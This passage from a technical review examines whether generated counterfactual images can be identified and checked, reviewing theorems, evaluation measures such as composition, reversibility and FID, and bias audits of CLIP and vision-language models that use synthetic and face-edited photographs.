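Faces differ in many ways at once, so their noise has many dimensions and no single order from low to high. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that, in general, data then cannot determine a unique counterfactual. For any given model, they construct a rival that fits the data equally well but gives different counterfactuals. Image generators usually draw their noise from a standard normal distribution in many dimensions, which rotation leaves unchanged. Rotating the noise for women only therefore produces exactly the same population of pictures.

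Suppose two models describe nose size and face width, each measured from the average for the person's sex. In the first model, these equal the noise terms $U_1$ and $U_2$ for everybody. In the second, that holds only for men, while women's nose size is $-U_2$ and their face width is $U_1$. A man with a nose two units above average and average face width has $U_1 = 2$ and $U_2 = 0$. His counterfactual as a woman has a large nose and average face width in the first model, but an average nose and a wide face in the second. Both models produce the same variety of women's faces. The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so a larger collection of photographs would not help.

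Since a separate proof for every set of assumptions would be laborious, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose measuring how wrong a trained model could be. They train a second model to fit the data as well as the first while disagreeing with its counterfactuals as much as possible:

$$\max_{\theta_2} \; \mathbb{E}\big[D(x'_{\theta_1}, x'_{\theta_2})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta_2) = L(\theta_1).$$

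Here $x'_{\theta_1}$ and $x'_{\theta_2}$ are the two models' counterfactuals for the same case, $D$ measures the disagreement between them, and $L$ is the loss for fitting the data. The second model represents a truth that the data cannot rule out. In practice this training was unstable, so it used a target for the disagreement that was raised step by step.

The method was tested on two artificial problems. The first used the equation relating brightness to thickness in Pawlowski and colleagues' digits, which meets the conditions for uniqueness. As the theorem predicts, the second model fitted the data less well as soon as its counterfactuals began to differ from the first model's. The second problem had two noise terms and a two-dimensional outcome produced by a randomly initialised neural network. Here the disagreement could rise to about 1 before the fit worsened, where 1 is the average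 squared difference between the actual and counterfactual outcomes. In the worst case, the learned counterfactual is therefore no closer to the truth than the unedited original would be.

The method gives less assurance than a proof, because training may fail to find the worst rival. Both problems were also tiny compared with problems involving photographs, where the search would be much harder.

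### Assumptions that restore a single answer

Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, show that two models can use different noise and still agree on every counterfactual. They agree if each noise term of the first model can be translated one-to-one into the corresponding term of the second, so that the probabilities match and the equations give the same results. Chen and Du call this exogenous isomorphism. In the nose example no such translation exists, because the noise would have to be rotated for women but not for men.

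They then prove that all models with the same data are isomorphic under the following assumptions:

- The order in which the variables cause one another is known.
- The noise terms of different variables are independent, which excludes hidden common causes.
- Every combination of values has some probability density.
- The mechanisms are triangular and monotonic. If a variable has several components, one can list them so that each depends only on its own noise and that of the components before it, and always rises or always falls with its own noise.

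The last assumption suits tabular data better than images. For an image, someone would have to choose an order for the pixels, and a different order can lead to a different counterfactual.

Chen and Du tested neural networks of this kind only on synthetic data. One test used 50 artificial datasets with three to eight variables each. When all the assumptions held, so that the counterfactual was unique in theory, one of their four designs still had an average counterfactual error of 0.46. The error rose to 0.53 when the noise terms were dependent, 0.67 when the mechanisms were not triangular and 0.79 when the causal order was reversed.

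De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, do not need an order of pixels. They choose the way of turning noise into images that moves the noise the smallest total squared distance, which is unique by a classical theorem. This choice excludes the rotated model, because a rotation moves the noise farther than necessary. The proof requires independent noise with as many dimensions as the image, a fixed choice of noise distribution, and image densities that are positive throughout a convex region. Photographs hardly satisfy the last condition, since the average of two faces is usually a blur. Adding a little random noise to the images can help.

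De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues write that earlier image generators, including the hierarchical autoencoder that two of them helped develop, lack identification and so cannot support causal claims. Their own theorem provides identification only if the real process takes the shortest route from noise to faces. Nobody has a biological reason to think it does, so the shortest-route rule is best seen as a clear convention that makes different laboratories' edits agree.

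### What a causal graph guarantees for an edited photograph

Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that image counterfactuals are almost never identifiable from photographs and their labels, even if the causal graph is known. One reason is that photographs contain unlabelled features. The paper's example is like the coin example, with age in place of sex. Ageing leaves a smile unchanged in one model and always reverses it in another.

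Data may not settle a counterfactual even when the features are labelled. Suppose 20 percent of young men and 40 percent of old men have grey hair, and age and grey hair have no hidden common cause. Then 40 of every 100 young men would have grey hair if they were old. If the 20 who are already grey stayed grey, the other 20 would come from the 80 who are not, so a young man without grey hair would have a 25 percent probability of having it if he were old. If none of the 20 stayed grey, all 40 would come from the 80, and the probability would be 50 percent. The data and the causal graph allow any probability in between. Adding the assumption that ageing never removes grey hair fixes the probability at 25 percent.

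Pan and Bareinboim accept such ranges and require only that an edit stay within them. The user lists the features that matter, called the care set, and a model counts as consistent if its edits change those features with probabilities inside the tightest possible bounds. They prove that any model that fits the data exactly and obeys the causal graph is consistent. For features that the attribute cannot affect, the bounds shrink to a single value, so making someone older, for example, must never change the person's sex.

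They tested this on coloured digits, some with a blue bar across the top. When a red 3 with a bar becomes a 6, the digit should stay red, and the bar should disappear with a probability between 66 and 100 percent. Their model stayed within these bounds in repeated runs, while three earlier methods did not. They also tested it on faces from CelebA-HQ, where 71 percent of the young people are women and 66 percent of the old people are men. Their age edits kept the person's sex in the examples they show, and two other methods often changed it. They report no error rates for the faces.

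The theorem requires a correct graph, labels with a limited number of values, and features that can be read from the picture without error. Its guarantee doesn't cover features outside the care set, so if smiling is outside the set, a counterfactual may add or remove a smile with any probability. An auditor would have to include every feature that might affect the classifier's output, and she may not know all of them before the audit.

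Because training a separate model for each causal graph takes a lot of computation, *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) adapts Stable Diffusion, an existing text-to-image model, without retraining it. The method lets the features that the edited attribute affects change and keeps everything else the same. The user must know the graph and supply labels or text prompts for the attribute and for a backdoor set, meaning variables that account for the attribute's non-causal associations with the picture. The other features need no labels. Given these inputs, the method guarantees that certain direct effects of the attribute change with probabilities inside the bounds, but the answer is still not unique.

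In one test, turning a red 1 into a 7 should thicken a bar with a probability between 73 and 82 percent. A model built on these principles fell within that range without labels for the bar's width, and two non-causal methods did not. But that model was trained on the digits. For Stable Diffusion, Pan and Bareinboim show only example pictures, such as a sunny garden that becomes rainy while the woman in it gains an umbrella. The algorithm also cannot exactly identify which features the attribute leaves alone. It compares two directions of change and assumes that the unwanted parts cancel, so the proof covers an ideal version of the edit.

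### Reporting a range

If the data allow many answers, an auditor can report all of them. This is called partial identification, and Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, apply it to tables:

1. An algorithm finds the causal graphs that fit the statistical dependences in the data, allowing for hidden common causes. The researchers remove graphs that make no sense, such as those in which a criminal charge affects someone's age.
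2. They represent each hidden cause by a limited number of states. They prove that this loses nothing as long as the observed variables are discrete. For four yes-or-no variables, 17 states are enough.
3. A program repeatedly draws hidden causes and equations at random that reproduce the data, and calculates the effect of the protected attribute in each.
4. The middle 95 percent of these results form the reported interval.

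On 50,000 invented records, the intervals contained the true values of all three effects measured. A second test used the COMPAS data on criminal defendants to examine how race, age and sex affect the probability of a risk score above 5 out of 10. All the variables had two values, and each interval came from 4,000 draws.

Here the indirect effect runs through the charge and the earlier offences, and the direct effect bypasses them. The spurious effect is the part of the gap between groups that comes from common causes. The table gives the intervals in percentage points, with their widths in brackets:

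| Change | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other races to African-American | 0, by the graph | 0, by the graph | 23.5 to 27.7 (4.2) |
| Under 30 to over 30 | −23.5 to 0.1 (23.6) | about −10 to 10 (20) | −26.1 to 31.6 (57.7) |
| Female to male | 0, by the graph | −5.8 to 17.4 (23.2) | −12.8 to 15.2 (28.0) |

The interval for race is narrow because the graph contains no path from race to the score, which makes the direct and indirect effects zero by assumption. The spurious effect is then the difference between the groups, 25.4 points, which anyone can calculate without a counterfactual. Under this graph, COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, but if policing affects how many earlier offences Black defendants have on file, both the graph and that conclusion are wrong. Rho and colleagues warn that another algorithm might find a different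 graph, and they argue that the spurious effect should count as unfair.

For age, they conclude that being over 30 directly lowers the score, although the interval just reaches zero. For defendants over 30, being younger would directly raise the probability of a high score by 3.3 to 45.1 points, which supports the conclusion. But their estimate of the direct effect across all defendants ranges from −0.4 to 9.8 points, mostly in the opposite direction. The sign of the effect therefore seems less certain than their conclusion suggests.

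### When the interval includes zero

An auditor whose interval includes zero can say that her data and assumptions do not establish an effect, but she can't conclude that the model is fair, because zero is only one of the values that remain possible. A narrow interval, such as −1 to 1 point, would show that any average effect is small. The interval for the indirect effect of sex in COMPAS runs from −5.8 to 17.4 points, which is compatible with no effect and with a serious one, and Rho and colleagues rightly call the results for sex inconclusive.

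Even if an average effect has a narrow interval around zero, the effect could be positive in some groups and negative in others. Rho and colleagues estimate that being male would raise the probability of a high score by 7.9 to 47.4 percentage points for women with a misdemeanour charge and at most two earlier offences. For women with a felony charge and more than two earlier offences, they estimate that being male would lower that probability by 2.0 to 40.8 points. Neither interval includes zero, but the interval for the average over both groups easily could.

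The auditor should also check what kind of interval she has. Rho and colleagues' intervals leave out the most extreme 5 percent of the draws, and the draws depend partly on how the program chooses among models that fit equally well. In the coin example, a program that treated every flip rate as equally likely would report a 95 percent interval from 2.5 to 97.5 percent. That interval excludes the flip rate of model 1, which is zero, although model 1 fits the data perfectly. A worst-case bound would run from 0 to 100 percent. Rho and colleagues suggest approximating such a bound with the smallest and largest draws.

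Collecting more records of the same kind narrows the interval only by reducing sampling error. To narrow it further, the auditor needs to measure another variable or make another assumption, such as that ageing never removes grey hair, and she should report the interval both with and without the addition.

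## How can a generated counterfactual be checked?

An auditor can't compare the edited picture of the civil engineer with a correct one, because nobody can photograph the woman he would have been. She can only check whether the edit has the properties a correct picture would have. An edit that lacks any of these properties is wrong, but having them all doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

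Monteiro and colleagues treat the editor as a black box $f(x, a, a')$ that takes a picture $x$, its actual attributes $a$ and the requested attributes $a'$, and returns an edited picture. They test it for three properties that counterfactuals have in every structural causal model.

Composition means that an edit that requests no change makes none. If $d$ measures the distance between two pictures, the error is

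$$d\big(x,\; f(x, a, a)\big).$$

Reversibility means that editing there and back returns the original:

$$d\big(x,\; f(f(x, a, a'), a', a)\big).$$

Effectiveness means that the edited picture shows the requested attribute. An attribute predictor $h_k$ reads attribute $k$ from the picture, and $d_k$ compares the reading with the requested value:

$$d_k\big(h_k(f(x, a, a')),\; a'_k\big).$$

In the screening test, the correct editor is $f(x, a, a') = x + 4(a' - a)$. A null edit, which requests no change, leaves the man's score at 17, and changing his sex twice takes it from 17 to 13 and back. But an editor that wrongly used one point instead of four would also pass both checks, taking his score from 17 to 16 and back in the second.

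Reversibility also assumes that no two originals lead to the same edited picture, which is doubtful for faces. If the engineer's beard disappears when he becomes a woman, a viewer can't tell from the new portrait whether it was short or long. To restore it exactly, the editor would need to have encoded its shape invisibly in the woman's picture. Monteiro and colleagues accept that in most real cases it is hard to know whether an edit should be reversible.

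They tried the measures on coloured digits, asking each editor for a different digit. Two of the editors were useless by design. One returned every picture unchanged, and the other was an autoencoder without its encoder, which drew the requested digit from a random code and ignored the original. For the two errors, lower is better:

| Editor | Composition error | Reversibility error | Digits read as requested |
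|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged picture | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.5% |
| Autoencoder without encoder | 19.0 | 19.0 | 97.1% |
| Autoencoder | 6.0 | 7.7 | 98.7% |
| GAN | 4.9 | 9.2 | 94.3% |

A good score on one of these measures means little without the others. An editor that returns the picture unchanged has perfect composition and reversibility, and only its effectiveness of 10.5 percent, about chance level for ten digits, shows that it does nothing. The autoencoder without an encoder does well on effectiveness although it preserves nothing of the original.

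Repeating the null edit can expose a slow loss of identity. After ten rounds, the full autoencoder's composition error rose from 6.0 to 17.4, close to the 19.0 of the version that does not use the original.

A model can also score well on composition when the images contain no individual detail beyond their labels. In one set of computer-drawn shapes, six labelled attributes determine the whole picture. An autoencoder could redraw each picture from its labels alone, so its error was 1.6 after both one round and ten.

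For face images, users can choose between lower composition error and higher effectiveness. Monteiro and colleagues changed smiles using a hierarchical autoencoder with 42 layers of codes. Inferring all 42 layers from the photograph gave a composition error of 3.7 and an effectiveness score of 0.85 out of 1. Inferring only 8 and drawing the rest at random raised the error to 20.9 and the score to 0.93.

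### Minimality, realism and the benchmark

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of editor on the same data. It leaves out reversibility, because not every edit can be undone, and adds measures of realism and minimality.

For realism they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network trained to recognise objects turns every picture into a list of features. If $m_p$ and $C_p$ are the mean and covariance of these features for real pictures, and $m_q$ and $C_q$ those for edited ones, then

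$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_q - m_p \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_q + C_p - 2(C_q C_p)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID means that the edited pictures, taken together, look more like the real ones. Because FID compares whole sets, an individual portrait can look fake even when the FID is low. An editor that returned every photograph unchanged would score almost perfectly.

Minimality means that the picture changes no more than the edit requires. Melistas and colleagues measure it with the counterfactual latent divergence (CLD). A separate autoencoder gives the distance $D$ between the codes of the original and of the edit. Let $P_{\text{new}}$ be the share of real pictures with the new attribute value that are within distance $D$ of the original, and $P_{\text{old}}$ the share of those with the old value that are at distance $D$ or more. Then

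$$\mathrm{CLD} = \log\big(w_1 e^{P_{\text{new}}} + w_2 e^{P_{\text{old}}}\big),$$

where the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ depend on the attribute. A low score requires an edit to move the engineer farther than most other men are from him, but not as far as most real women are. This measure does penalise an unchanged picture. Its distance is zero, so $P_{\text{old}}$ is 1, and with two weights of one half it would score 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

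The table gives results for CelebA with a causal graph in which age and sex affect beards and baldness. The last two rows are from *Causal-Adapter*, which used the same benchmark in 2026. The first four score columns show effectiveness as F1, which accounts for both missed and false detections and is 100 when there are none. Composition is the LPIPS distance after one null edit.

| Editor | Age | Sex | Beard | Baldness | Composition | FID | CLD |
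|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 35.0 | 90.9 | 29.6 | 41.2 | 0.282 | 59.4 | 0.299 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 65.4 | 94.9 | 44.1 | 61.1 | 0.122 | 35.7 | 0.305 |
| GAN | 41.3 | 98.2 | 23.3 | 49.2 | 0.276 | 27.9 | 0.304 |
| *Causal-Adapter* | 58.5 | 99.9 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 0.017 | 8.2 | 0.310 |
| *Causal-Adapter*, attention step | 57.1 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 51.4 | not given | 5.2 | 0.301 |

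In 2024 the hierarchical autoencoder led on most datasets and measures, although on this dataset the GAN made more realistic pictures and changed sex more reliably. The autoencoder failed when Melistas and colleagues tried it on sharper photographs, 256 pixels on each side. In 2026 the diffusion model in *Causal-Adapter* did much better on composition and realism, but the autoencoder still scored better on age and baldness. On brain scans, the diffusion model had an FID of 9.1, compared with 74.7 for the autoencoder (lower is better).

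No editor did well on beards, and the best score for a requested change of beard is only 52. The minimality scores are so close together that they hardly distinguish the editors, and the plain autoencoder ranks first on them despite its blurred pictures.

Recent reversibility scores come from CelebA-HQ. The diffusion model of Rasal and colleagues (2025) had an average pixel error of 0.185 after changing glasses and changing them back, and *Causal-Adapter* reduced this to 0.049. Which version of *Causal-Adapter* preserves identity better depends on the measure. The version built on a newer image generator had a larger reversibility error, 0.086, but kept edited faces closer to the originals, with an LPIPS distance of 0.060 instead of 0.084.

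The choice of distance can matter as much as the choice of editor. Melistas and colleagues used two distances to measure composition on CelebA with a simpler graph. The GAN was best by average pixel difference (115) and the hierarchical autoencoder was worst (129), but the hierarchical autoencoder was best by LPIPS (0.063, against 0.290 for the GAN). They trust LPIPS more because it matched what they saw in the pictures, while pixel differences give better scores for such things as plain backgrounds.

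### Predictors that reward the wrong change

Effectiveness depends on the attribute predictor, which is trained on the same kind of data as the editor. In the example of 10,000 faces, a predictor that used only hair length would be right about sex 89 percent of the time. Suppose an auditor uses it to check two edits meant to change a short-haired man into a woman. The first only lengthens his hair, and it passes because the predictor classifies the result as female. The second changes his jaw and removes his beard but keeps his hair short, as a body-only edit should, and it fails because the predictor still classifies the result as male.

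Monteiro and colleagues found that replacing good predictors with ones trained on correlated data barely changed the ranking of the editors. This is reassuring for someone choosing between editors, but it doesn't help an auditor who needs to know whether a particular set of edits took effect.

Rare attributes also cause problems. When Melistas and colleagues edited people's ages, which should also affect baldness, the F1 score for baldness was about 2 out of 100 for all three editors. They attribute this to the small number of bald people in the data, which could have harmed the editors, the predictor or both.

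An editor can reach a high accuracy without responding to the requests if most of them are for the same value. Stumpf and Quinzan (2026), in *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, used classifiers to score edited chest X-rays. One earlier method had an accuracy of 85 percent for the requested disease status, but its ROC-AUC was only 0.45, where 0.5 is guessing. For the direction from which the X-ray was taken, the same method had an accuracy of 86.0 percent with no variation between runs, which suggests that the classifier gave nearly every edit the same label.

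### Null edits in a guided diffusion model

Composition has no single value for a guided diffusion model. In the method that Xia and colleagues describe, abduction uses the network's ordinary noise prediction, and only the prediction step adds guidance. Suppose nobody requests a change, so the attribute list $c$ stays the same. At a given noisy image $x_t$, the guided prediction still differs from the ordinary one by

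$$(\omega - 1)\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t)\big].$$

This is zero only if the guidance weight $\omega$ is 1 or the attributes make no difference to the prediction. With a weight of 3, a null edit of a smiling man therefore tends to exaggerate his smile and his masculinity instead of returning his portrait unchanged.

If the auditor turns the guidance off for the null edit, composition will look nearly perfect, but she will have tested a different editor from the one she uses in the audit. Factored guidance has a similar problem. The null edit changes no attributes, so the affected group is empty and the weight that matters most in an actual change of sex is never used. If she keeps sex in the affected group anyway, she gets a different score. A composition score for such a model means little unless the auditor states the guidance she used.

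A coarse label can also cause a composition error. Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024), in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, show a face halfway between smiling and not smiling that CelebA-HQ labels "not smiling". When their model redraws the face with that same label, it changes the expression to fit the label.

### Passing the checks without being right

For handwritten digits with known equations, one can compute the true counterfactual and see how much the checks miss. Wu and colleagues did this for a change in the thickness of the strokes. They tested two versions of their own method and the second model of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, in which the codes depend on the attributes:

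| Method | Error in thickness | Error in brightness | Error against the true picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.044 | 0.0220 |
| Wu and colleagues, simplified | 0.32 | 0.052 | 0.0067 |
| Wu and colleagues, full | 0.20 | 0.042 | 0.0042 |

The first method's pictures are more than three times as far from the correct ones as the second's, even though the first method does slightly better on thickness and brightness. Those two attributes do not capture the shape and slant of the individual digit. A composition test might have revealed some of this difference, which is another reason to report the measures together.

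Even together, composition, effectiveness and reversibility cannot identify the true counterfactual. Monteiro and colleagues cite two theorems stating that these properties are necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in causal models. An editor that satisfies them therefore follows some causal model, but not necessarily the one that produced the photographs. In the coin example, an editor that reverses every smile when it changes a person's sex satisfies all three. A null edit leaves the smile unchanged, changing the sex and then changing it back restores the smile, and the edited face has the requested sex. A smile predictor would detect the reversal, but it counts as an error only if the auditor has already decided that sex does not affect smiling.

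Newer methods have the same limit. Stumpf and Quinzan's method predicts counterfactuals without a causal graph. They write that neither it nor the methods they compared it with can recover the true answer when the data are consistent with several.

### What people can and cannot judge

People can notice changes for which nobody has trained a predictor, such as a missing earring or a different facial expression. Wu and colleagues suggest that faces are a popular test because anyone can judge an edited face without special knowledge. Human checks are also a practical way to remove failed edits, as in the construction of CelebA-CF.

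People can judge some properties of a generated counterfactual but not others. In a study by Dash and colleagues, 66 people tried to pick out the edited faces, which tested whether the edits looked artificial. Someone who sees the original and the edit side by side can also judge whether they show the same person. But no rater knows what the engineer would have looked like as a woman, and raters who have to guess may rely on stereotypes. They might reject a short-haired woman in a tie as a poor edit, although that is what the body-only edit requires.

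Raters may also accept a change because it suits the person. Wu and colleagues found that their model added glasses that matched the wearer's style. They point out that this could be unfair if some groups received certain types more often, and that the model cannot identify such a pattern as unintended because CelebA does not label styles of glasses. A rater who looked at one convincing face at a time would not notice the pattern either.

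Some attributes are invisible to people. Radiologists, for example, generally cannot tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although neural networks often can. A radiologist can judge whether an edited X-ray shows a plausible chest, but checking whether the edit changed the signs of race requires a model that predicts race.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues had to rely on a predictor when they edited chest X-rays. The table shows the predictor's ROC-AUC for identifying race before and after the second round of training. The correct answer was the requested race in the first row and mainly the patient's own race in the other rows.

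| What the edit changed | Before the second round | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.584 | 0.867 |
| Sex | 0.745 | 0.839 |
| Age | 0.749 | 0.807 |
| Disease | 0.752 | 0.793 |

After the second round, the predictor identified the requested race in race-edited X-rays more easily than it identified patients' own race in X-rays edited in other ways. The model may have learned how X-rays differ between groups. Or, because the same predictor guided the training, the model may have learned patterns that this predictor responds to. If the edit had added a smile to a face, a person could tell which explanation was right by looking at the picture.

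Using a separate predictor for the evaluation, as Melistas and colleagues did for the hierarchical autoencoder, is a partial remedy, but two predictors trained on the same X-rays may have the same weaknesses. Xia and colleagues applied a more demanding test to changes of sex in 2024. They trained a new predictor on edited X-rays alone and tested it on real ones. The same test for race would not require anyone to see race in the image, but it would still not show whether a particular patient's edited X-ray is the right counterfactual.

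### One wrong edit that passes

In an invented set of portraits, men look straight into the camera on average, at 0 degrees, while women look an average of 10 degrees to the side. The angles vary equally in both groups. The averages differ because the agency that photographed most of the women asked them to look past the camera. The labels cover sex, age, glasses and smiling, but not gaze direction.

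An editor trained on these portraits learns to turn the eyes 10 degrees to the side when it changes a man into a woman, and to turn them 10 degrees back when it changes a woman into a man. The engineer looks 2 degrees to the side, and his edited portrait shows a convincing woman looking 12 degrees to the side. Sex did not cause the difference in gaze, so the correct edit would have left the gaze at 2 degrees.

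The auditor applies all five measures:

| Measure | Wrong edit | Correct edit |
|---|---|---|
| Composition: gaze after a null edit | 2° | 2° |
| Reversibility: gaze there and back | 2°, 12°, 2° | 2°, 2°, 2° |
| Effectiveness: predicted probability of "woman" | 98% | 98% |
| Minimality: CLD | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Realism: FID, using gaze as the only feature | 0 | 100 |

The predictions for age, glasses and smiling are also unchanged. For minimality, suppose 2 percent of the women in the set are as close to the engineer as his edited portrait is, and 60 percent of the men are at least as far away. With equal weights, the score is $\log(0.5\,e^{0.02} + 0.5\,e^{0.6}) = 0.35$. The eyes take up so few pixels that leaving them unedited would not noticeably change these shares.

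The wrong edit scores better on realism than the correct one. If the editor turns all the men into women with the wrong edit, their average gaze becomes 10 degrees, the same as the real women's, so the distance is zero. The correct edit would keep the average at 0 degrees, which gives a distance of $(0 - 10)^2 = 100$.

Suppose the program under audit classifies people in video interviews as paying attention whenever their eyes are within 8 degrees of the camera. It accepts the engineer's original portrait and rejects the edited one, so the auditor records a flip and wrongly concludes that the program treats women worse. The program ignores sex and would have accepted the correct edit. Someone might notice the change in the eyes by comparing the two portraits, but would find nothing wrong with the edited one alone. A gaze predictor would detect the error, but the auditor would have to suspect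 the eyes before she thought of training one.

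## Do audits with generated images agree with real images?

An edited portrait can pass every check and still contain an error like the turned eyes, so some researchers test the audit's result instead. They repeat the audit with real photographs or run it on simulated data where they know which models are biased. In the few comparisons available, a model often treats the same group worse on both generated and real images, but the size of the gap differs widely. In one case, even the direction of the gap differs.

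When the two disagree, the generated images are not necessarily at fault, because real photographs of different groups also differ in clothing and background.

### Counterfactual sets by the thousand

The largest audits use entirely synthetic images. Howard and colleagues built the *SocialCounterfactuals* collection from 54,080 captions, which combine 260 occupations with pairs of attributes drawn from race, gender and physical characteristics such as being old, obese or tattooed. For example, "A photo of an Asian female doctor" belongs to a set of twelve captions that differ only in race and gender.

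To keep the pictures in a set alike, the generator reused part of its attention (the record of which words affect which parts of the picture) from one caption to the next. Reusing it for more steps keeps the pictures closer together but can block the requested change. Howard and colleagues therefore varied the amount at random, made 100 candidates for every caption, and filtered the 5,408,000 results:

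1. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, had to find every picture similar enough to its caption and to the others in its set.
2. A classifier removed sexual content, which was 0.9 to 2.7 percent of the pictures.
3. A further test removed sets in which CLIP could not detect the intended attributes in enough of the pictures.

Only about 3 percent of the pictures, 170,832, remained after filtering. In a sample of 100 race and gender sets, 90.8 percent of the pictures matched their captions before the last filter and 97.5 percent did afterwards. But the filter favours people whose race and gender CLIP can classify easily, and many real people are harder to classify.

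Howard and colleagues used the collection to test six models that rank pictures by how well they fit a text. For a neutral text such as "a construction worker", they retrieved as many pictures as there were groups and calculated

$$\text{MaxSkew} = \max_g \log\frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ among the retrieved pictures}}{\text{desired share of group } g}.$$

On a fifth of the occupations, the average score for race and gender was 1.02 for the model CLIP, 0.98 for FLAVA and 1.40 for ALIP. Only ALIP is clearly more skewed than chance would produce. A model that picked 12 pictures at random from 12 equally large groups would score about 1.0 on average (with natural logarithms), because the most common group would usually appear two to four times.

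The baseline is rough, however. CLIP and FLAVA scored zero for several occupations, a result that random picks would produce about once in 19,000 tries. Perhaps the twelve versions of one picture look so alike that these models rank them together. An average near 1.0 can also hide bias if the same group repeatedly comes first across occupations.

CLIP scored much lower on two collections of real photographs, 0.269 on VisoGender and 0.323 on PATA. Howard and colleagues conclude that their synthetic collection reveals more skew. But the lower scores don't show that CLIP is less biased on real photographs, because the maximum score depends on the number of groups compared. VisoGender compares only two genders. With two equal groups the score cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while with twelve groups it can reach 2.48.

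A later audit by Howard and colleagues showed the same synthetic pictures to models that answer questions about images. Five open models and GPT-4o produced more than 57 million responses to prompts such as a request for five keywords about the person. Software then rated the toxicity $t$ of each response from 0 to 1. The bias score for a set of pictures was

$$\text{MaxToxicity} = \max_g t_g - \min_g t_g.$$

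This score also needs a baseline, because the models sample their answers at random. The most and least toxic of a dozen answers would differ even if race and gender had no effect. The gap also tends to grow with the size of the set. For the keyword prompt, LLaVA-13b averaged 0.12 on sets of 12 pictures that varied race and gender, and 0.25 on sets of 30 that varied race and physical characteristics. Part of the 0.25 probably comes from the larger set, but physical characteristics clearly matter too, since sets of only 10 pictures that varied them along with gender averaged 0.20.

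The groups that received the most toxic answers provide better evidence. In the sets with the largest gaps, pictures of Black people drew the most toxic answer in 40 to 50 percent of cases, although they made up 2 of the 12 pictures. Pictures of obese people did so in 60 to 80 percent of cases, although they made up 2 of 10. Random variation would not produce this pattern for the same groups across five models. GPT-4o's answers were less toxic, but it refused 4 to 6 percent of the keyword requests about obese people, roughly five times its rate for other groups. Such refusals count as harmless in a toxicity score.

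Howard and colleagues also gave the five open models the same prompts with the 4,934 real photographs in PATA. As with the synthetic images, all five produced the most toxic text about Black people, and BakLLaVA was the most toxic model. The photographs do not form matched sets, so the sizes of the gaps cannot be compared. The agreement on direction is still some evidence for the pattern, because the generator's quirks and the differences in background between real photographs are separate sources of error.

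### Editing only the face in a real photograph

A third design replaces only the face in a real photograph. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. They used one of Google's image editors to make ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders, and instructed it to preserve the clothes, pose and background. The average change was 0.141 inside the face region and 0.022 outside it. In a sample of the edits, GPT-4o recognised the intended race and gender 97.9 percent of the time.

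Chen and colleagues gave the pictures to five vision-language models in three tasks:

| Task | What the model received | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two people | Two versions of one photograph | Men seemed to earn more; women seemed safer to approach |
| Pick a salary or education level | One version | Higher salaries for men; mixed results for education |
| Recommend a salary | One version and a short biography | Size and direction varied by model and occupation |

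The first task produced the most extreme results. On income, one group won more than 90 percent of the comparisons in between 59 and 79 percent of the group pairings. But the prompt asked the models to approximate how people judge others by appearance, including stereotypes, and a model can follow that instruction without applying the stereotypes in ordinary use.

The evidence is weaker for salary recommendations, which come closer to a real decision. Across all occupations, the effect of race was statistically significant for Llama 3.2 (p < 0.001) but not for GPT-5 (p = 0.055) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (p = 0.47). Chen and colleagues point out that pooling the occupations cancels out effects in opposite directions.

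They also compared Gemini's answers on their edits with its answers on VisBias, a collection of real photographs in which the scenes vary. The score below measures how far the answers for one group depart from the answers for everyone, and zero means no difference:

| Group | Salary, real photographs | Salary, face edits | Education, real photographs | Education, face edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
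| Women | 7.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Men | 11.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| White | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Asian | 12.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Latino | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For salary, every group's difference shrinks when only the face varies, so clothes and settings probably account for much of the gap in the real photographs. For education, the difference grows for Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people. Context can therefore hide or exaggerate a reaction to the face. The two collections also show different people, which may explain some of the contrast.

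The choice of editor matters as well. Chen and colleagues remade the versions of 12 photographs with an OpenAI editor and repeated the multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often the gap between groups had the same direction with both editors, across up to six occupations:

| Model and question | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, education | 67% | 75% |
| GPT-5, salary | 100% | 50% |
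| Gemini, education | 50% | 75% |
| Gemini, salary | 50% | 100% |
| Qwen, education | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen, salary | 50% | 50% |

Chen and colleagues correctly emphasise that the overall spread of answers changed little and that differences between groups appeared with both editors. But coin tosses would also produce 50 percent agreement. With so few photographs, an auditor should not report which gender a model favours in a single occupation based on one editor.

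### Bias scores from edited and real photographs

*Pinpoint Counterfactuals* compares bias scores most directly. Its masks confine the edit to visible skin, which the generator redraws as a man's or a woman's. The researchers made 1,212,082 edits from 606,041 web photographs of people. They measured the gender bias of one CLIP model with real photographs, with their edits and with *SocialCounterfactuals*.

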